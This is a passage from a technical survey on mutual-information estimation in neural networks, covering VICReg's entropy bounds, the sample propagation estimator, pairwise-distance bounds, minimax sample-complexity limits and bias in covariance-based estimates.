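Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, give a cleaner example of why the upper bound is "unsafe" to maximise. Representations spread evenly over a cube can have the same variance in every coordinate as an isotropic Gaussian. VICReg's statistics are then the same for both distributions, but the cube's entropy is lower by ½ ln(2πe/12), or 0.18 nats per coordinate, which is about 361 nats in a layer of 2,048 units. An optimiser can therefore maximise the VICReg objective without maximising the entropy. This is consistent with a proof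 in Balestriero and LeCun's own later paper, *LeJEPA* (2025), which reduces VICReg's conditions to zero mean and identity covariance and so leaves the rest of the distribution unconstrained.

This means that the value of the VICReg loss does not measure information. VICReg can still prevent collapse, since a collapsed layer has no variance.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested whether small input noise produces Gaussian activations in the layer before the output. They took ResNet-50 image networks trained with SimCLR or VICReg on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and drew 512 Gaussian samples around each test image. They then applied the D'Agostino–Pearson normality test, which checks for skewness and for tails that are too heavy or too light. The test did not reject normality at low noise, but the activations became clearly non-Gaussian as the noise grew. In the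 2022 version, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the VICReg network stayed closer to Gaussian than the SimCLR one.

The 2022 paper describes its low-noise result as rejecting non-Gaussianity "with an 85% probability", but a normality test cannot do that. A high p-value means only that the test found no evidence against a Gaussian. The paper also tested each output unit separately, and units can each look Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian. Nor does a normality test check that the covariance equals AΣAᵀ, which the entropy calculation uses. Still, the test would have caught a large departure from a Gaussian, and it found none at small noise.

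To check the overlap assumption, they plotted distances between raw images and found the largest distances in the more complex, real-world datasets. Overlap depends on distance relative to the noise. Samples from two isotropic Gaussians are confused 16 per cent of the time when the centres are 2σ apart, and about three times in ten million when they are 10σ apart. For small σ the assumption is probably safe in pixel space. If it holds, I(S;X) is already at its maximum of ln N.

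The requirement that each Gaussian fit inside one affine region is harder to satisfy, and neither test measures it. The 2023 paper infers it from the absence of overlap, but two Gaussians can be far apart and each still straddle many regions. Whether a Gaussian fits depends on how far xₙ lies from the nearest boundary. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, at initialisation, this distance is on average at least a constant divided by the number of neurons, and reports experiments in which it stayed roughly constant during training. With millions of neurons, that lower bound is tiny. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) found that the regions around data points were small even in simple networks with one hidden layer. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) gives an exact method for measuring the distance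 in piecewise linear networks.

The strict assumption probably fails in large networks at any noise level of practical interest. That may not matter much, because one unit crossing its kink barely changes the output of a wide network, and the normality test suggests that the outputs stay close to Gaussian. A more serious problem is that a narrow Gaussian around the original image does not describe the differences between the two views in VICReg training, which come from random crops, flips, colour changes and blurring. A crop, for example, changes most of the pixels at once. Widening the Gaussian enough to cover such changes would break the affine approximation.

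### Better entropy estimates and better training

If VICReg maximises a crude approximation of entropy, a better approximation might train better networks. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tried adding two others, LogDet and PairDist, to VICReg and to BYOL, a self-supervised method without contrastive pairs. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its representations. LogDet uses the determinant of the full covariance matrix and gives a tighter upper bound on entropy than VICReg does. PairDist, a method of Kolchinsky and Tracey, computes a lower bound on the entropy of a mixture from the distances between its components. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent. ConvNeXt and ViT (Vision Transformer) are image-network designs, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

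| Data and network | VICReg | + LogDet | + PairDist | BYOL | + LogDet | + PairDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.32 | 90.27 | 90.37 | 89.21 | 90.11 | 90.19 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ConvNeXt | 51.02 | 52.91 | 52.61 | 52.24 | 53.19 | 53.47 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT | 52.12 | 54.89 | 53.70 | 53.44 | 54.67 | 54.33 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt | 70.09 | 71.23 | 71.10 | 70.01 | 71.20 | 71.39 |
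| CIFAR-100, ViT | 70.12 | 70.61 | 70.50 | 69.59 | 70.79 | 71.09 |

Every variant beat its original, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, with standard errors of about 0.1 to 0.3 over three runs. The lower bound, PairDist, beat the upper bound, LogDet, in five of the ten comparisons and lost the other five. When added to VICReg, the method the theory is about, PairDist lost four out of five. These results don't support the authors' claim that the lower bound, which is the bound the theory favors, did best. The experiments support the claim that a better entropy term helps on small datasets (the authors lacked the computing power for larger ones), but they provide little evidence about whether that term should be an upper or a lower bound.

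The paper also tracks the entropy of the representations while training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Entropy rose for VICReg, SimCLR and BYOL, and was highest for VICReg and lowest for SimCLR. The estimates use PairDist with a Gaussian of constant variance around each representation. This assumes noise in the representation, which the paper's approach was meant to avoid, and does not use the covariances AΣAᵀ. Differential entropy also depends on scale, so comparing methods that scale their outputs differently is risky.

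A separate theorem in the 2023 paper bounds the error of a linear classifier trained on the frozen representation. The bound falls as the two views agree more closely and as the rank of the covariance matrix increases, and VICReg encourages both. The bound does not assume the Gaussian data model or use mutual information, and on CIFAR-10 its correlation with the measured generalisation gap was 0.96. It is a better-supported reason to expect VICReg to work than the information bound.

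### Random inputs or random networks?

One argument for input noise is that it is an assumption about how the data arose, so it leaves the model and its training unchanged, unlike noise in the layers. An experiment also compared the two, training VICReg with noise either in the input or, following Goldfeld and colleagues, in the network's representations. The table compares each noisy network with a deterministic one using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that reaches 1 when two sets of representations match up to rotation and scale.

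| Noise level | Accuracy, noisy network (%) | Accuracy, noisy input (%) | Similarity, noisy network | Similarity, noisy input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 50.2 | 52.8 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 48.1 | 52.3 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

The accuracies are for ConvNeXt on Tiny-ImageNet, where the noiseless network reached 53.1 per cent. On CIFAR-100, noise of 0.2 lowered accuracy from 70.1 per cent by 1.2 points when added to the input and by 3.0 points when added inside the network.

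Input noise looks better in every row, but the rows do not compare equivalent amounts of noise, because a standard deviation of 0.1 means something different for a pixel than for an activation. Matching the two kinds of noise by how much information they leave would be fairer, but the paper does not do this. The noiseless baseline of 53.1 per cent is also two points above the 51.02 per cent that the paper reports for VICReg with ConvNeXt on Tiny-ImageNet. The paper does not explain this difference, which is larger than most of the gains from the new entropy terms.

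Input noise need not be Gaussian. According to *Efficient Distribution Matching of Representations via Noise-Injected Deep InfoMax* (2024), the usual way to avoid infinite mutual information is to augment the data at random, for instance by cropping. Training already uses random augmentation, so there is no need to invent a distribution around each image. However, the output no longer has a simple Gaussian form.

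### Later work

Researchers have mostly kept the account of VICReg and dropped the Gaussian inputs. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) also derives VICReg by treating the representations as Gaussian when estimating their entropy, but it models only the representations. Arnez and Gomez-Villa likewise add constant noise to the representation, which makes h(T|S) constant, so maximising the information is equivalent to maximising h(T). They call this noise an interpretive device and do not claim that real systems contain it. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) also puts noise in the representation, but as part of the trained model. The noise is either additive, with a size that depends on the input, or Gaussian dropout, which multiplies activations by random factors.

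LeCun, a co-author of both original papers, has since helped to write a bound that avoids most of the problems above. Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization*, start from the fact that representations may have no density, and so add Gaussian noise of size β to T. With L for the mean squared difference between the two views per unit, and τ for the standard deviation of the chosen q, their bound is

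I(T;T′) ≥ h(T + βZ) − (k/2)[ln(2πτ²) + (L + β²)/τ²].

The entropy is now finite, and the inequality holds without any assumption about regions or overlap. The bound is tightest at τ² = L + β². If the representations are isotropic Gaussian with variance v, the bound becomes (k/2) ln[(v + β²)/(L + β²)]. This is the Gaussian channel formula, with the disagreement between views acting as extra noise.

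Kappiyath and colleagues train a second network to estimate the gradient of the log density of T + βZ, rather than approximating the entropy from two moments, and use that gradient to push the representations apart. A large Vision Transformer trained this way on ImageNet reached 75.57 per cent accuracy with a linear classifier. They state that the quantity they optimise is neither an estimate of the entropy nor a bound on the mutual information. It gives the direction in which entropy rises, which is enough for training, but not how large the entropy is.

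## How is the information estimated from samples when the noise is known?

Measuring information in nats requires the value of an entropy, not just its gradient. When a layer contains Gaussian noise of known size β, that value can come from samples. Goldfeld and colleagues developed a method for their noisy networks and named it the sample propagation (SP) estimator. A layer in such a network has the form

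T = M + βZ,

where M is the layer's output before its own noise and Z is Gaussian noise with unit variance. M is random as well, because it already contains the noise of the earlier layers. Its distribution has no usable formula in a trained network, but running the network produces samples of it. The distribution of βZ is known exactly. The estimator therefore uses samples for M and the formula for the noise.

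### The algorithm

1. Split the information into two parts: I(S;T) = h(T) − the average over inputs s of h(T|S = s).
2. Run n inputs through the network once each, with the noise of the earlier layers switched on, and stop just before the noise of the layer under study. This gives n vectors m₁, …, mₙ.
3. Place an isotropic Gaussian of standard deviation β on each vector and average them. The result is a mixture density, g(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(t; mᵢ, β²I).
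4. Compute the entropy of g by Monte Carlo, that is, by averaging over random draws. Add fresh noise βz to each mᵢ, evaluate −ln g(mᵢ + βz), and take the mean.
5. For each input sᵢ, run the network many more times with fresh noise. Build a separate mixture from these runs and compute its entropy as in step 4.
6. Subtract the average of the entropies in step 5 from the entropy in step 4.

Step 5 is unnecessary in the first hidden layer because the only noise there is the layer's own, so h(T|S) is exactly (k/2) ln(2πeβ²) for a layer of k units. If two equally likely inputs produce first-layer activations 2β apart, their Gaussians overlap a good deal and the information is 0.34 nats. At 4β apart it is 0.63 nats, close to the maximum of ln 2.

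The same procedure gives the information about the label. One groups the vectors by class in step 5, instead of by input.

Step 4 adds little error. For tanh layers, Goldfeld and colleagues bound its mean squared error by 2k(2 + β²)/(β²nr), where r is the number of noise draws per centre. With ten units, β = 0.1, 10,000 centres and 100 draws per centre, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.063 nats. Most of the estimate's error comes from having only n samples of M.

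### Why knowing the noise helps

An estimator that has only samples of T must infer the shape of T's density from the gaps between them. With n samples in k dimensions, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks like n^(−1/k). For a layer of ten units, halving the gap takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many samples.

The SP estimator avoids this. The true density of T at a point t is the average of N(t; M, β²I) over all values of M, and g(t) is the average of the same expression over n samples of M. So g(t) is correct on average at every t. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in any number of dimensions, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

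A kernel density estimator, the standard general method, also places a small Gaussian on each data point, but its data points are samples of T, which already include the noise. Its Gaussians therefore blur the density a second time. Removing this extra blur requires narrowing the Gaussians as n grows, which leaves fewer samples contributing to the estimate at each point. The SP estimator can keep its Gaussians at width β because the true density includes that blur.

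The number of dimensions, k, still matters because the entropy depends on the density everywhere, and a wide layer has a lot of space to cover. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Between a distribution and n samples from it, this distance generally shrinks like n^(−1/k). Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* that it shrinks like cᵏn^(−1/2) when both are smoothed with Gaussian noise, where c does not depend on n or k. The error in the entropy estimate has the same form.

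The method with the better rate can still have a larger error at practical sample sizes. With c = 2 and k = 10, the quantity cᵏn^(−1/2) drops below n^(−1/k) only after about 34 million samples. Both rates omit constants, so choosing between the methods also requires experiments.

The entropy estimates in steps 4 and 5 are too low on average. Entropy is a concave function of the density, so the average entropy of many sampled mixtures is lower than the entropy of their average. In the first layer, where h(T|S) is exact, this makes the information estimate too low as well. In later layers both entropy estimates are too low and the errors partly cancel, so the information estimate can be too high or too low.

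### The error bound

For tanh layers, and with n extra runs per input in step 5, the expected absolute error of the SP estimator is at most

2Δ + k ln(1 + 1/β²) / (4√n).

Here Δ bounds the expected error of a single mixture entropy and counts twice, once for h(T) and once for the conditional entropies. The remaining term bounds the error from averaging over n inputs instead of all possible ones. A conditional entropy is at least (k/2) ln(2πeβ²), from the layer's noise alone, and at most (k/2) ln(2πe(1 + β²)), because no unit has variance above 1 + β². The standard deviation of a quantity is at most half its range, and averaging n independent values divides the standard deviation by √n.

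The bound depends on the width of the layer but not on the width of the network's input, because the noise limits how much of the input's structure the layer can pass on.

The appendix of Goldfeld and colleagues' paper on information flow gives an explicit bound, Δ = max(1, β⁻ᵏ) · 2^(k+2) · √(k/n). *Estimating Differential Entropy under Gaussian Convolutions* (Goldfeld, Greenewald and Polyanskiy, 2018) gives an earlier bound that is about twice as large at the settings below. The table uses β = 1 and a billion samples. Its last column is (k/2) ln 2, the most information a tanh layer can hold at that noise level. All values are in nats.

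| Units | Error bound, 2018 | Error bound, 2019 | Most information possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 1.73 |
| 7 | 0.086 | 0.043 | 2.43 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 3.47 |
| 12 | 4.02 | 1.79 | 4.16 |

At 12 units, the 2018 bound is almost as large as the largest possible answer. Also, β = 1 is a lot of noise for a tanh unit, and at β = 0.1 the 2019 bound is 10ᵏ times larger than at β = 1. A second bound in the appendix also covers ReLU layers and grows more slowly as β shrinks, but for ten tanh units at β = 0.1 it still takes about 10²⁰ samples to guarantee an entropy error below one nat.

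These guarantees are for the worst possible distribution of M. No estimator can avoid an exponential dependence on k in that case, but real layers may be much easier.

### Adding noise to the input

The estimator carries over to a deterministic network with noisy input, provided that some representation noise remains:

T = f(S + σE) + βZ.

For each clean input sᵢ, the estimator draws r noise vectors, runs the r noisy copies through the network, and places a Gaussian of width β on each output. The r Gaussians from one input give h(T|S = sᵢ), and all nr Gaussians together give h(T). The information estimate is h(T) minus the average of h(T|S = sᵢ) over the inputs, and it always lies between 0 and ln n. The shortcut for the first layer no longer applies, because the input noise has already spread each input's activations.

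The number of copies matters most when the input noise is large compared with β. Suppose a layer has ten units, the input noise reaching each unit is independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, and β = 0.1. The input noise then raises h(T|S) by (10/2) ln 26 = 16.3 nats above the entropy of the layer's own noise. A mixture of r Gaussians of width β can exceed the entropy of a single one by at most ln r, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 copies. The estimate of h(T|S) is therefore at least 9.4 nats too low, and removing this error would take more than ten million copies per input.

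The method fails when β = 0 because each output is then a single point, with no Gaussian of known width to place on it. If one uses a tiny width anyway, none of the Gaussians overlap. The entropy of the whole mixture then exceeds that of a single Gaussian by ln(nr), and the entropy for one input exceeds it by ln r. The estimated information is the difference, ln n, for any network that sends the copies to distinct points. The error bound also goes to infinity as β → 0.

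Input noise smooths the received input X = S + σE, but this smoothing has a known form only at the input and just after the first weight matrix W. If the rows of W are linearly independent, a reversible linear map can make the noise after W isotropic. Tanh is also reversible, so the estimator still works for a tanh first layer that is no wider than its input. After the next weight matrix, the noise is no longer Gaussian and depends on the input. The Jacobian approximation provides a Gaussian for each input, but the SP guarantee does not cover the approximation's error.

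### Bounds from pairwise distances

Monte Carlo is not the only way to compute the entropy of a Gaussian mixture. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, replace it with a formula that uses only the distances between the components. For n equally weighted components,

h ≈ (average entropy of a component) − (1/n) Σᵢ ln[(1/n) Σⱼ e^(−D(i,j))].

The formula gives an upper bound on the mixture's entropy if D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It gives a lower bound if D is the Bhattacharyya distance, which depends on how much two densities overlap.

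For Gaussians that all have width β, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is ‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖²/(2β²) and the Bhattacharyya distance is a quarter of that. The upper bound on the information in a first layer, or in any deterministic network with noise added at the end, is therefore

I(S;T) ≤ −(1/n) Σᵢ ln[(1/n) Σⱼ exp(−‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖²/(2β²))].

The lower bound is the same expression with β doubled. When the two inputs are 2β apart, the true information is 0.34 nats and the bounds are 0.22 and 0.57. When they are 4β apart, the true information is 0.63 nats and the bounds are 0.57 and 0.69.

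The two bounds are equal when every pair of components either nearly coincides or lies far apart, so they are exact for tight, well-separated clusters. Kolchinsky and Tracey tested them on mixtures of 100 Gaussians, estimating the true entropy by Monte Carlo. In ten dimensions, the bounds were closer to the true entropy than the older formulas at every spacing of the centres, though they were loosest at intermediate spacings. They also remained accurate as the number of dimensions rose from 1 to 60.

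An older kernel formula, which evaluates the log density only at the centres, gives an entropy exactly k/2 nats below the upper bound, where k is the number of units in the layer. This offset doesn't affect comparisons between settings of the same layer, but it makes comparisons between layers of different widths wrong. For a layer of 50 units, the absolute entropy is 25 nats below the bound.

The distances also have closed forms for Gaussians with unequal covariances, so one can use them with the Jacobian approximation, where each input has its own covariance. Without β, each of these Gaussians may lie in a lower-dimensional plane. The divergence between two Gaussians in different planes is infinite, and if this is true of every pair, the upper bound rises to ln n.

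Both bounds apply to the entropy of the mixture built from the n centres. They bound h(T) itself only if those n inputs are the whole input distribution. Otherwise the mixture's entropy is on average lower than h(T), and even the upper bound can fall below h(T). The pairwise formula replaces only the Monte Carlo step, which Goldfeld and colleagues preferred because it was the fastest method they knew. The formula is smooth and needs no random draws, so it is convenient inside a training objective.

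### Noise assumed only at measurement

In their experiments with measurement noise, Saxe and colleagues used the pairwise bounds, assumed a noise variance of 0.1, and treated the test examples as the entire input distribution. Under these assumptions, the layer's noisy activity follows a Gaussian mixture with one component per example, so there is no sampling error. For the digit images, they plotted the range between the lower and upper bounds.

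The digit network has three final hidden layers of only 20 units because the kernel estimate is more accurate in few dimensions. The choice of noise is separate from the choice of estimator, and even the exact results for deep linear networks depend on the assumed β.

Saxe and colleagues also tried to avoid choosing a noise level. When the noise has constant size, the information falls by the same amount as h(T), so they estimated h(T) from distances to nearest neighbours, using a method of Kraskov and colleagues. They added 10⁻¹⁶ to each distance to keep its logarithm finite when two activations coincided. Activations with continuous noise never coincide, which suggests that they used noiseless activations, whose entropy is not the h(T) of a noisy layer.

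Other papers choose β from the data. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) scales the noise variance with the largest activation in each layer, so layers with larger outputs get more noise. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) uses the same scaling with a base value of 0.001. It also tries choosing the variances that make the observed activations most likely, while requiring that the estimated information decrease from layer to layer. This requirement comes from the data processing inequality, which does not apply when noise is added to a separate copy of each layer. It can therefore force the estimates to decrease with depth even when the quantities being estimated do not.

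### Comparisons with general-purpose estimators

General entropy estimators need only samples of T, which one can produce by adding simulated noise to the samples of M. Goldfeld and colleagues compared the SP method's entropy step with three of them: a kernel density estimator, the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator (which uses nearest-neighbour distances), and a weighted version of it. In theory the weighted version also reaches an error rate of n^(−1/2), though how its error depends on k is unknown.

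In the main test, M came from 2ᵏ narrow Gaussians at the corners of a k-dimensional cube, with k = 5, 10 and 15 and noise levels from 0.01 to 0.5. The SP method's entropy estimate converged faster than the other three and scaled better with dimension. The weighted estimator deteriorated badly at 15 dimensions. The kernel estimate was unstable and very sensitive to the kernel width, even after the width was tuned on similar mixtures with known entropies. In the 2018 version of the experiments, the kernel estimate still missed the true entropy with ten million samples at the larger noise levels, in every dimension.

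The test suits the SP estimator. The Gaussians at the corners had a standard deviation of 0.02, much smaller than most of the noise levels, so M was nearly a discrete variable with 32, 1,024 or 32,768 values. Once each corner has been sampled many times, further samples add little. Activations in a trained network may be spread more evenly.

The authors also tested their estimator on a small network with tanh layers of 8, 9 and 10 units, trained to 98 per cent accuracy on points arranged in three spirals. At β = 0.2, their estimate of the entropy of the ten-unit layer converged with fewer samples than the kernel and nearest-neighbour estimates. They left out the weighted estimator because it performed poorly. The true entropy is unknown here, so the experiment shows faster convergence but cannot directly show that the final value is right.

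The highest-dimensional test used codewords from an error-correcting code of length 32 as the signal, with each bit sent as +1 or −1, and noise with β = 2. With up to 100,000 samples, the SP method's estimates were far closer to the true information than its competitors' were. But the code contains all 2³² possible words, so the 32 bits are independent and the problem splits into 32 identical one-dimensional ones. Each contributes 0.11 nats, for a total of about 3.6 nats. Such heavy noise also makes estimation much easier, so this result is not evidence that the method works for layers of that width at β = 0.1.

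### Choosing β and n

Goldfeld and colleagues recommend choosing the noise level β like any other training setting, by performance on held-out data, since a little noise can help a network generalise. In practice they sometimes used a larger β, because estimation needs more samples when there is less noise. Raising β makes the estimate more accurate but also changes the network and the quantity being estimated, so results at different values of β are not comparable.

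The theorem gives a starting point for choosing n, the number of samples. In experiments on the small network with 4,096 input patterns, the authors aimed for an error of about 0.8 nats, a tenth of the vertical scale of their plots. By the theorem, this required 4 billion samples, which was too much computation because a curve over training needs a new set of entropy estimates at every point. They therefore tested a few points on each curve, lowering n until the computation was manageable and checking that the estimate stayed stable. They settled on 4 million samples, and adding more did not change the results.

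The figure of 4 billion appears to come from treating c as a fixed number. With the explicit tanh formula for Δ, the same target in a three-unit layer at β = 0.005 would require about 10¹⁸ samples. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for these curves, and the evidence for their accuracy is the stability check.

That check has a weakness, which the authors describe. Resampling the data shows the variance of the estimate but not its bias, so the estimates can be similar to each other and still far from the truth. Increasing n a thousandfold is more informative, but a bias that shrinks slowly could still go unnoticed.

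The estimator can be checked for bias on a case where the exact information is known, such as a linear network with Gaussian inputs. The test should use a linear layer of the same width, with the same β and n and a similar spread of activations. If the estimator misses the exact value, those settings are not safe for the nonlinear layer. A match is weaker evidence that they are safe, because the activations of a trained nonlinear layer can have a much more complicated distribution.

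## How many samples does an accurate estimate need?

An estimator's bias is its average error over many repetitions with fresh samples, and its variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their own average. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Averaging ten independent runs cuts the variance to a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, note that bias is usually a more serious problem than variance, particularly for continuous variables.

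### The ln n ceiling

The plug-in method places a Gaussian of width β on each of n noiseless activations and computes the entropy of the mixture g. Suppose the only noise is at the measured layer. A draw from g amounts to picking one of the n centres at random and adding noise. Once you know which centre it was, only the noise is uncertain, and the choice of centre has entropy ln n. Therefore

h(g) ≤ h(βZ) + ln n.

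The information estimate is h(g) − h(βZ), which can't exceed ln n because g is a mixture of n Gaussians, each with entropy h(βZ). It equals ln n when the Gaussians don't overlap. Noise in earlier layers doesn't raise this limit, because the method then subtracts conditional entropies that are at least h(βZ).

The true information is known when the layer is the noisy input itself and the input has 784 independent Gaussian coordinates. With input variance s² = 1 and noise variance σ² = 0.25, it is 392 ln 5, or about 631 nats. An estimate from 4 million samples can't exceed ln(4,000,000), or about 15.2 nats. Two random inputs are typically about 40 units apart, which is 79 times the noise standard deviation, so the Gaussians centered on them don't overlap and every run gives 15.2 nats. The variance is practically zero and the bias is −616 nats. Ten times as many samples would add 2.3 nats, and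 reaching 631 nats would take about 10²⁷⁴ samples.

Halving the sample lowers a saturated estimate by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which makes saturation easy to recognise. The ceiling is harmless if the n examples are defined as the whole input distribution, but not if they are a sample from a wider population.

Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the entropy estimate is biased downward by exactly the mutual information between the n samples and a single draw from g. The draw has the true distribution of T when averaged over all possible sample sets, and distribution g once the samples are known, so the average difference between the two entropies is the information that the samples provide about the draw.

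They also proved a lower bound on the bias for the worst distribution of activations between −1 and 1. At β = 0.1, and for any width k from 12 to 10,000 units, making this bias negligible takes at least 2^(0.99k) samples, or about 0.9 million for 20 units and 870 million for 30. The bad distribution consists of 2ᵏ equally likely points on a grid, far enough apart that the noise rarely makes one look like another. A sample much smaller than 2ᵏ misses most of these points.

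### The worst case for any estimator

A cleverer method might avoid this bias. But Goldfeld and colleagues proved that no method can avoid the exponential growth for every distribution, even if it knows β. Any estimator that gets h(T) to within η nats for every distribution of activations in the cube [−1, 1]ᵏ needs a number of samples of order at least

2^(γk) / (ηk).

The exponent γ is positive, depends on β and shrinks as the noise grows. The theorem holds for large enough k and small enough η, with thresholds that depend on β. This is a minimax lower bound, meaning that it concerns the best possible estimator on that estimator's worst-case distribution.

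The proof turns entropy estimation into a communication problem:

1. Treat the layer as a channel that transmits a point M of the cube and delivers T = M + βZ. Its capacity C is the largest amount of information that each coordinate can carry through the noise.
2. By Shannon's coding theorem, for any rate R below C and large k there is a codebook of about e^(kR) points in the cube that a decoder can tell apart from T almost without error.
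3. Let M be one of these codewords, with unknown probabilities. T nearly always identifies M, so I(M;T) ≈ H(M).
4. But I(M;T) = h(T) − h(βZ), and h(βZ) is known. A good estimate of h(T) is therefore also a good estimate of H(M).
5. Estimating the entropy of an unknown distribution over K outcomes takes at least on the order of K/(η ln K) samples. Here K = e^(kR), which is exponential in k.

The capacity depends strongly on the noise level β. For activations limited to ±1, it is about 0.11 nats per unit at β = 2, 0.34 at β = 1, and at least 1.6 at β = 0.1. For a layer of 50 units, the codebook has about 250 entries at β = 2, 20 million at β = 1, and more than 10³⁴ at β = 0.1. The theorem leaves out constants, so these figures give only the scale of the problem, not exact sample requirements.

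Assuming that the activations have a smooth distribution doesn't reduce the number of samples needed. One can split the Gaussian noise into two parts and count the first as part of the signal, which makes the signal smooth but leaves the entropy as hard to estimate as before.

### Guaranteed lower bounds

One might settle for less than an accurate estimate and ask only for a number that the true information almost certainly exceeds. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that such a number has to be small. Let B be any procedure that turns N independent samples of a pair of variables into a number, and suppose that for every possible distribution the true information is at least B with probability 0.99 or more. Then for any distribution and any N ≥ 50,

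B ≤ 2 ln N + 5

with probability at least 0.96. With 4 million samples the limit is 35.4 nats. A guaranteed bound of 631 nats would take about 10¹³⁶ samples.

The information between two discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either one, so it is enough to limit guaranteed lower bounds on entropy. The proof starts with a distribution that has a very large number of outcomes, sorted by probability. A second distribution keeps the kN² most likely outcomes as they are, where k is now a constant of about 34, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the next kN². It has at most 2kN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). A sample of size N from either distribution will almost never contain the same rare outcome twice, so the pattern of repeats looks the same in both. A valid lower bound must stay below ln(2kN²) on samples from the second distribution, so it must do the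 same on samples from the original. Dividing the ranges of continuous variables into cells reduces them to this case.

The theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution. An estimator without a guarantee may still be accurate on the data at hand, and the theorem does not cover methods that assume something about the distribution. If the 784-coordinate example is known to be Gaussian, 10,000 samples and a corrected covariance formula recover its 631 nats to within about a nat. The plug-in method assumes Gaussian noise, so the theorem does not cover it either, but its estimates cannot exceed ln n, which is lower than the theorem's limit.

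### Why nearest-neighbour methods fail at high information

High mutual information is hard to estimate even in two dimensions. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) studies estimators based on nearest-neighbour distances, including the popular one by Kraskov and colleagues. For two scalar variables with mutual information I, these estimators need at least about e^(I−ε) samples to get within ε of I. They add up logarithms of neighbour counts, and with N samples the sum can't go much above ln N, however strongly the variables depend on each other.

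In one example, X is uniform on [0, 1] and Y = X + ηU, where U is also uniform on [0, 1]. As η shrinks, the mutual information between X and Y approaches ln(1/η). At η = 10⁻⁶ it is 13.8 nats, and estimating it to within 0.1 nats requires at least 900,000 samples, even though X and Y are each a single number. In simulations, the number of samples needed was higher than this minimum but grew at the same exponential rate.

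The cause is that the estimator assumes local uniformity. It draws a box around each point and its nearest neighbours, and treats the density inside as constant. When Y is nearly a function of X, the points lie on a thin line through the box and most of the box is empty. The estimated density is then far too low, and so is the estimated mutual information.

Gao and colleagues replace the box with a rotated rectangle fitted to the neighbours, and add the logarithm of the ratio of the two volumes to the estimate. With 5,000 samples of noisy functional relationships, the corrected estimate kept rising as the noise shrank, whereas the standard one levelled off. The correction needs more neighbours in wide layers. Five neighbours span at most five directions, so in a layer with 100 dimensions the fitted rectangle has zero volume. The neighbourhood must contain at least as many points as there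 are dimensions, and still be small enough for the data to be roughly flat inside it.

### When the estimate is too high

For jointly Gaussian variables, the covariance formula ½ ln(|Σ_A||Σ_B| / |Σ_AB|) has no ceiling, and with few samples it errs in the opposite direction. Suppose A and B are independent, with d_x and d_t coordinates. The true information is zero, but in a finite sample every one of the d_x·d_t pairs of coordinates has some accidental correlation r, and r² averages about 1/n. A pair with correlation r adds −½ ln(1 − r²), or about r²/2, to the formula. The total is spurious information of about

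d_x d_t / (2n).

For two 768-dimensional activations and 10,000 samples this is 29.5 nats. Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, a paper on financial data, gives the exact bias for independent Gaussian samples:

½ Σᵢ [ψ((n − i + 1)/2) − ψ((n − d_x − i + 1)/2)], with i running from 1 to d_t.

ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large arguments. The table shows the values, in nats, that Rice's formulas give for two independent 768-dimensional blocks.

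| Samples | d_x d_t / (2n) | Exact bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 147.5 | 258.1 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 29.5 | 32.0 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.005 |

At 10,000 samples the bias is more than 500 times the standard deviation, so repeating the experiment would give 32 nats every time, and a researcher might mistake this for a reliable result. With fewer than 1,536 samples (the sum of the two dimensions), the joint covariance matrix is singular and the formula gives infinity.

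The bias also grows with each added coordinate, whether or not it is informative. At 10,000 samples, widening the second block from 768 to 3,072 units raises the spurious information from 32 to 148 nats. The uncorrected estimate would therefore be 116 nats higher for the wider layer even if both layers were independent of the first block.

### Corrections and their limits

Rice shows that the bias of the covariance formula is the same whatever the true dependence between the blocks. Subtracting this bias therefore gives an exactly unbiased estimate without knowing the true dependence. Rice tested the prediction on daily returns of eight carbon-intensive industries and four financial ones, shifting one group in time to break any real link. The predicted spurious information was 0.0660 nats, and the estimates averaged 0.0653. The close match is encouraging because financial returns aren't Gaussian,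 though 8 and 4 are small dimensions. *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix* (2013) gives a related correction for the entropy of one Gaussian vector, which is negligible when the dimension is fixed but not when it grows with n.

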